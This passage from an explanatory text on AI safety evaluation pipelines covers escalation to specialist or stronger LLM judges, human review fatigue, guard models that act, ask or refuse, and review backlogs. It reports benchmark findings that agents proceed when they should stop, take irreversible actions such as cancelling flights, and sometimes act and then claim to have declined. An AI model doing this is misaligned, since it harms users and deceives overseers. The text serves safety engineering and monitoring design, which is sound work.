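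With five specialists, sending every flagged input to all of them takes 52,200 calls, about 5% more than the ordinary load. This recovers inputs that the router sent to the wrong specialist, and it suits the lawsuit question, which needs both medicine and law. But it also produces more false alarms. If each specialist wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs and their mistakes are independent, the five together wrongly flag 4.9%.

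Calling every specialist doesn't help with an input that none of them can judge, such as the request to poison a neighbour's dog in a version of RouteGuard without a physical-harm domain. Reward models would each still score the answer about deck cargo. Wide disagreement between the scores would be a warning, but agreement wouldn't show that any of them was right.

### A stronger judge

A stronger judge may handle subjects that the other evaluators can't, but each call is slower and more expensive. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses such a judge sparingly. A reward model with 8 billion parameters first compares two responses to a prompt. If its uncertainty is too high, the system sends the comparison to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model.

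The uncertainty measure comes from a method called a spectral-normalised Gaussian process. Let φ be the features of the pair of responses after a fixed random transformation. The uncertainty is

u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ),

where λ is a scaling constant and Σ is a covariance matrix computed after training. Each training pair shrinks Σ in the direction of its own features. The product φᵀΣφ is therefore small for a pair that resembles much of the training data and larger for an unfamiliar one. If λφᵀΣφ is 0.2, u is 1.10, and if it is 1.0, u is 1.41. With a threshold of 1.35, the reward model would judge the first pair and DeepSeek-R1 the second.

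A high u is different from a close call. In a close call, the two responses are about equally good, so the reward model's logit is near zero even on a familiar subject. Xu and colleagues argue that a stronger judge adds little in such cases, because people disagree about them too.

The table compares sending the most uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1 with sending the same number at random. Without DeepSeek-R1, accuracy was 87.3% on RewardBench and 68.0% on RM-Bench, which contains pairs where a response's style can mislead the evaluator. When DeepSeek-R1 judged every pair, accuracy was 92.3% on RewardBench and 88.1% on RM-Bench.

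| Benchmark | Share of pairs sent | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

The comparison slightly overstates the method's advantage, because DeepSeek-R1 took longer on the uncertain pairs. On RewardBench, sending it the most uncertain 24.1% took 540 seconds, about as long as sending it a random 42.5%. At equal time, the advantage was 1.5 percentage points.

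Safety comparisons on RewardBench were an exception. At the largest budget, sending uncertain pairs raised accuracy on these comparisons from 89.4% to 90.0%, while sending random pairs raised it to 91.6%. Perhaps the reward model had a low u for many of the safety comparisons it got wrong. On RM-Bench's safety comparisons, sending uncertain pairs did slightly better than sending random ones.

Xu and colleagues also used the system to train a chatbot. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, was 28.1% with the reward model alone, 29.8% when DeepSeek-R1 judged the most uncertain 18.3% of comparisons, and 28.5% when DeepSeek-R1 judged a similar number chosen at random.

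The system treats DeepSeek-R1's preferences as nearly certain. If the judge picks the wrong answer about deck cargo, that mistake can influence training more than an uncertain score from the reward model would have.

### When the stronger model is wrong too

Escalation improves a verdict only if the stronger model is right where the weaker one is wrong. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) measured how often this happens when a small model passes questions to a larger one. Their models answer questions rather than judge answers, but the same condition applies to a cascade of judges.

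Their main signal is semantic entropy. The small model answers the same question k times, and a second program groups the answers by meaning. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, the signal is

H = −(Σ p_c log p_c) / log k.

Ten answers that all agree give 0, ten different answers give 1, and a split of six, three and one gives 0.39.

On 250 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, semantic entropy predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871. It was less good at predicting whether the large model would correct them, with an AUROC of 0.734. The best threshold escalated 140 of the questions. The reported rates imply these outcomes:

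| Result of escalation | Questions |
|---|---|
| The large model corrected a wrong answer | 45 |
| Both models were right | 13 |
| The large model replaced a right answer with a wrong one | 6 |
| Both models were wrong | 76 |

Only about a third of the escalations helped, but accuracy still rose to 52.8%, compared with 37.2% for the small model alone and 48.4% for the large one alone. The combination beat the large model because it kept some of the small model's right answers to questions the large model would have got wrong.

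Escalation was less useful on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. In a preliminary test, both models were wrong on 72% of the questions, and the small model was never right where the large one was wrong. Pishehvar and colleagues concluded that the answers to these questions should be looked up, since neither model knew the facts. For a question about deck cargo, a stability manual may likewise help more than a larger judge.

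Computing the signal can also cost more than it saves. Suppose the pipeline samples the small model k times per question and escalates a share r of questions to the large model, which costs γ times as much per call. The average cost per question is then k + rγ, in units of one small-model call, compared with γ for always calling the large model. On GSM8K, with k = 10, γ = 12 and r = 0.56, the cascade cost 16.7 units per question instead of 12. With k = 5, it cost 11.6 units and reached 52.0% accuracy.

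Pishehvar and colleagues also found that a signal can look informative when it only tracks difficulty. On generated arithmetic problems, semantic entropy predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another. Multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations gave 0.839 and 0.830 without calling a model. A developer who uses a novelty score to decide when to escalate should compare it with similarly simple measures, such as input length.

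Semantic entropy also can't detect consistent mistakes. If the medicine judge gives the same wrong verdict on deck cargo ten times, the entropy is zero and the pipeline won't escalate the input.

### A person

A human reviewer can consult an expert, ask the user what they meant, or recognise a kind of harm that nobody has named yet. But reviewers need relevant knowledge, and a content moderator may be no better than the medicine evaluator at judging an answer about deck cargo. Reviewers also need to stay attentive when nearly everything they see is harmless.

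Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users by default to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. Many users avoided the prompts altogether, and 25% of interactive sessions started with them turned off, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

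In August 2026 Anthropic made a classifier the default reviewer on most of its subscription plans. The software news site InfoQ (2026) describes it as a two-stage system that lets safe operations through and sends ambiguous ones for further checks. One reason for the change, according to Vorwerck (2026) in *Running auto mode in production*, is that human review of every command becomes a bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

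The developer website Hyrax reports that in Anthropic's comparison of people with the classifier, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Anthropic was testing its own product, and a classifier may do worse on entirely new kinds of dangerous commands, but the decline in human attention is a problem for any review queue.

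If reviewers caught only 13.6% of the 450 harmful inputs in the daily queue, they would stop about 61. An operator can check for such a low catch rate by adding known harmful inputs to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

Hyrax also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. Approving most prompts may be reasonable, since most commands are harmless. Still, the difference suggests that people examine a few substantial decisions more carefully than many small ones. This is a reason to group related flags before showing them to reviewers.

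### Agents that act, ask or refuse

An AI agent can ask its user about an action before taking it. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a guard model with 4 billion parameters to choose between executing an action, asking the user and refusing. The model should ask when an action isn't harmful in itself but its purpose or target is unclear, and refuse when the action would be unacceptable whatever the user wanted.

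The model gives the three options probabilities p_E, p_A and p_R. If refusal has the highest probability, it refuses. Otherwise it computes

q = p_E / (p_E + p_A)

and executes the action if q is at least τ, a threshold chosen by the operator. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6 for executing, 0.3 for asking and 0.1 for refusing, so that q is 0.67. The threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error was 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a support-ticket service. Safety Sentry would therefore ask in the first case and act in the second. Changing τ never turns a refusal into an action.

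| Model | Overall accuracy | Asked when it should have acted | Acted when it should have asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 8.3% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6% | 3.7% | 57.8% |

Safety Sentry leads partly because it was trained on thousands of examples labelled by the same rules as the test, and the other models were not. On an email service that Chen, Hu and Wang left out of training, its accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. It also asked unnecessarily in 16.5% of the cases where it should have acted, about three times as often as on familiar services. These errors are fairly safe, but they add to the fatigue the system was meant to reduce.

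Agents without such a guard model often fail to stop. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent can properly carry out the first version, but the second has a single change that makes it wrong to proceed, such as a missing detail or a conflict between two records. An agent passes only if it completes the first version and refuses or asks a question in the second, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

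The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. On average, the models were right on 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% of those they shouldn't have. Within each model, success on one version of a pair was nearly unrelated to success on the other, so skill at completing tasks doesn't seem to help a model hold back when it should. Newer models may do better.

The agents carried on in 19.7% of cases where they should have stopped. In another 17.8% they took no wrong action but never told the user that anything was wrong. In 2.6% they acted and then claimed to have declined. Several models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had seen the evidence. A pipeline therefore shouldn't rely on the agent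 to escalate, and needs its own check before any action that can't be undone.

### Blocking by default

Blocking every flagged input needs no further evaluator and stops every harmful input the monitor flags. With the daily load above, it would block 9,990 harmless inputs along with 450 harmful ones. Blocking them all is better than letting them all through only if a harmful input does more than about 22 times as much damage as a needless block.

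That is likely for bank transfers or the deletion of medical records, and unlikely for recipe requests. The damage from a block also varies. Someone asking about a possible overdose can't wait two days for a reviewer, so for medical questions the pipeline needs an immediate fallback, such as directing the user to emergency services.

An operator can often limit an agent's powers instead of stopping it, for example by letting it read files but not change them until someone has reviewed the flag. Claude Code offers a sandbox that isolates tools so they can't do dangerous things. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs its own configuration.

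### Recording "no verdict"

While an input waits for a decision, the pipeline should record it as having no verdict. RouteGuard outputs "safe" both for inputs that an evaluator has cleared and for inputs that no qualified evaluator has checked.

Counting unjudged inputs as safe can distort the operator's statistics. Suppose a pipeline judges 9,000 inputs, finds 90 of them unsafe, and gives no verdict on another 1,000. If it records those 1,000 as safe, the overall rate of unsafe inputs appears to be 0.9%. If 500 of those 1,000 are unsafe, the true rate is 5.9%.

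A "safe" label on an unexamined input can also affect training. A developer who trains the next guard model on logged "safe" inputs would teach it to accept harms that nobody had examined. Adding those inputs to a novelty detector's reference data would make similar inputs look familiar, and the detector would stop flagging them.

Reward models need an equivalent label. The system by Xu and colleagues converts a tie between two responses into a reward difference of zero. If the pipeline recorded an abstention the same way, training would treat two answers about deck cargo as equally good even though nobody had compared them. Leaving the pair out of training would avoid this.

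Rules that bypass an evaluator can create the same problem. Claude Code users can set rules that let certain commands run without asking for permission. In auto mode, Anthropic suspends the broadest of these rules, such as one that allows any Python command, because they would let commands skip the classifier.

### Why novel inputs arrive in bursts

The daily average also hides bursts, because novel inputs often share a cause. A news event, a new product feature or a jailbreak shared online can lead thousands of people to send similar inputs within hours. Launching a service in a new country can have the same effect if the monitor flags the local language, as one monitor nearly always did with harmless Swahili conversations. An attacker can also flood the queue deliberately.

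A review team sized for the average load can take a long time to recover from a surge in flags. Suppose reviewers can handle 500 flags an hour around the clock, and the usual load is 435. An event adds 2,000 flags an hour for six hours, leaving a backlog of 11,610. The team can then clear only 65 more flags an hour than arrive, so the backlog lasts more than a week.

Waymo's driverless taxis had this problem during a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo (2025) acknowledged that the outage caused a spike in requests and a backlog, and that delayed responses contributed to congestion in some cases. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that cars froze and caused traffic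 jams.

Handling each request separately may have made recovery harder. According to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the taxis were blocking others. Clearing the jam could require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as independent.

The cars already had a rule for dark signals, so the system was overwhelmed by the number of requests rather than by a situation it couldn't handle. The requests also had the same cause, so a single decision could apply to many cars. Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park. In January 2026, Smart Cities Dive reported that the company was rolling out an update to give its cars more context about regional power cuts.

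An evaluation pipeline can likewise group similar flags as they arrive and have a reviewer decide on each group. It also needs a rule, set in advance, for handling flagged inputs when the review queue is full. Letting them all through would give an attacker a reason to fill the queue, and blocking them all could shut out thousands of harmless users at once, so the rule should depend on how much harm each input could do.

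### From flagged inputs to new domains

Grouping flags also helps a developer extend the pipeline so that the same kind of input needn't go to a reviewer each time. In *Towards Open World Recognition* (2014), Bendale and Boult formalised this process in three parts: a classifier that can reject unknown inputs, a way to label the rejected ones, and a way to add the new classes without retraining everything. They assumed people would do the labelling.

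Their algorithm, Nearest Non-Outlier, represents each class by the mean μ_i of its examples in a learned feature space. The score for class i is proportional to

1 − d(x, μ_i) / τ,

where d is the distance from the input to the mean. If no class has a positive score, the algorithm labels the input unknown. With τ = 5, an input at distance 3 from its nearest class scores 0.4 and joins that class, while one at distance 6 is unknown. Once people have labelled enough unknown inputs as a new class, the algorithm computes their mean and adds it to the list.

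Bendale and Boult learned the feature space from 200 image categories, which took 22 hours, and then added 300 more categories almost instantly. In a test with those 500 known categories and 500 unknown ones, the algorithm was about 74% more accurate, in relative terms, than the same kind of classifier without a reject option. But the feature space stayed fixed as categories were added. Adding a veterinary mean to a router won't separate veterinary questions from medical ones unless the router's features already do.

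For a text pipeline, a developer can group flagged inputs by similarity and have reviewers label a random sample from each group. The sample has to be large enough to rule out a harmful minority. If 30 sampled inputs from a group contain nothing harmful, up to about 10% of the group could still be harmful.

If an existing evaluator judges the sample correctly, the developer can extend that evaluator's domain to cover the group and add some of the inputs to the novelty detector's reference data. If the inputs are harmless and need no specialist, the developer can mark them as such. A group that no evaluator judges well may justify a new domain if it is common or dangerous enough and there are enough labelled examples to train and test a new evaluator.

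Mo and colleagues simulated this last step by introducing RouteGuard's five domains one at a time. For each new domain, they trained a small specialist, left the existing specialists unchanged, and updated the router on 20% of the data from all the domains so far. For comparison, they fine-tuned single guard models on each new domain in turn. The single models got worse overall, especially at naming the violated categories, while RouteGuard kept more of its performance.

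The single models were probably updated without examples from earlier domains, which would favour RouteGuard in the comparison. The experiment also began with labelled examples of every new harm, so it did not test detection or labelling. A frozen specialist may never have learned to return "none" for harms added to the system later, so it could raise false alarms on them.

After adding a domain and repeating the detection tests, the developer can run the new evaluator on the stored inputs that had no verdict, including harmful ones that got through before the domain existed. The developer can find those inputs only if the pipeline didn't record them as safe.
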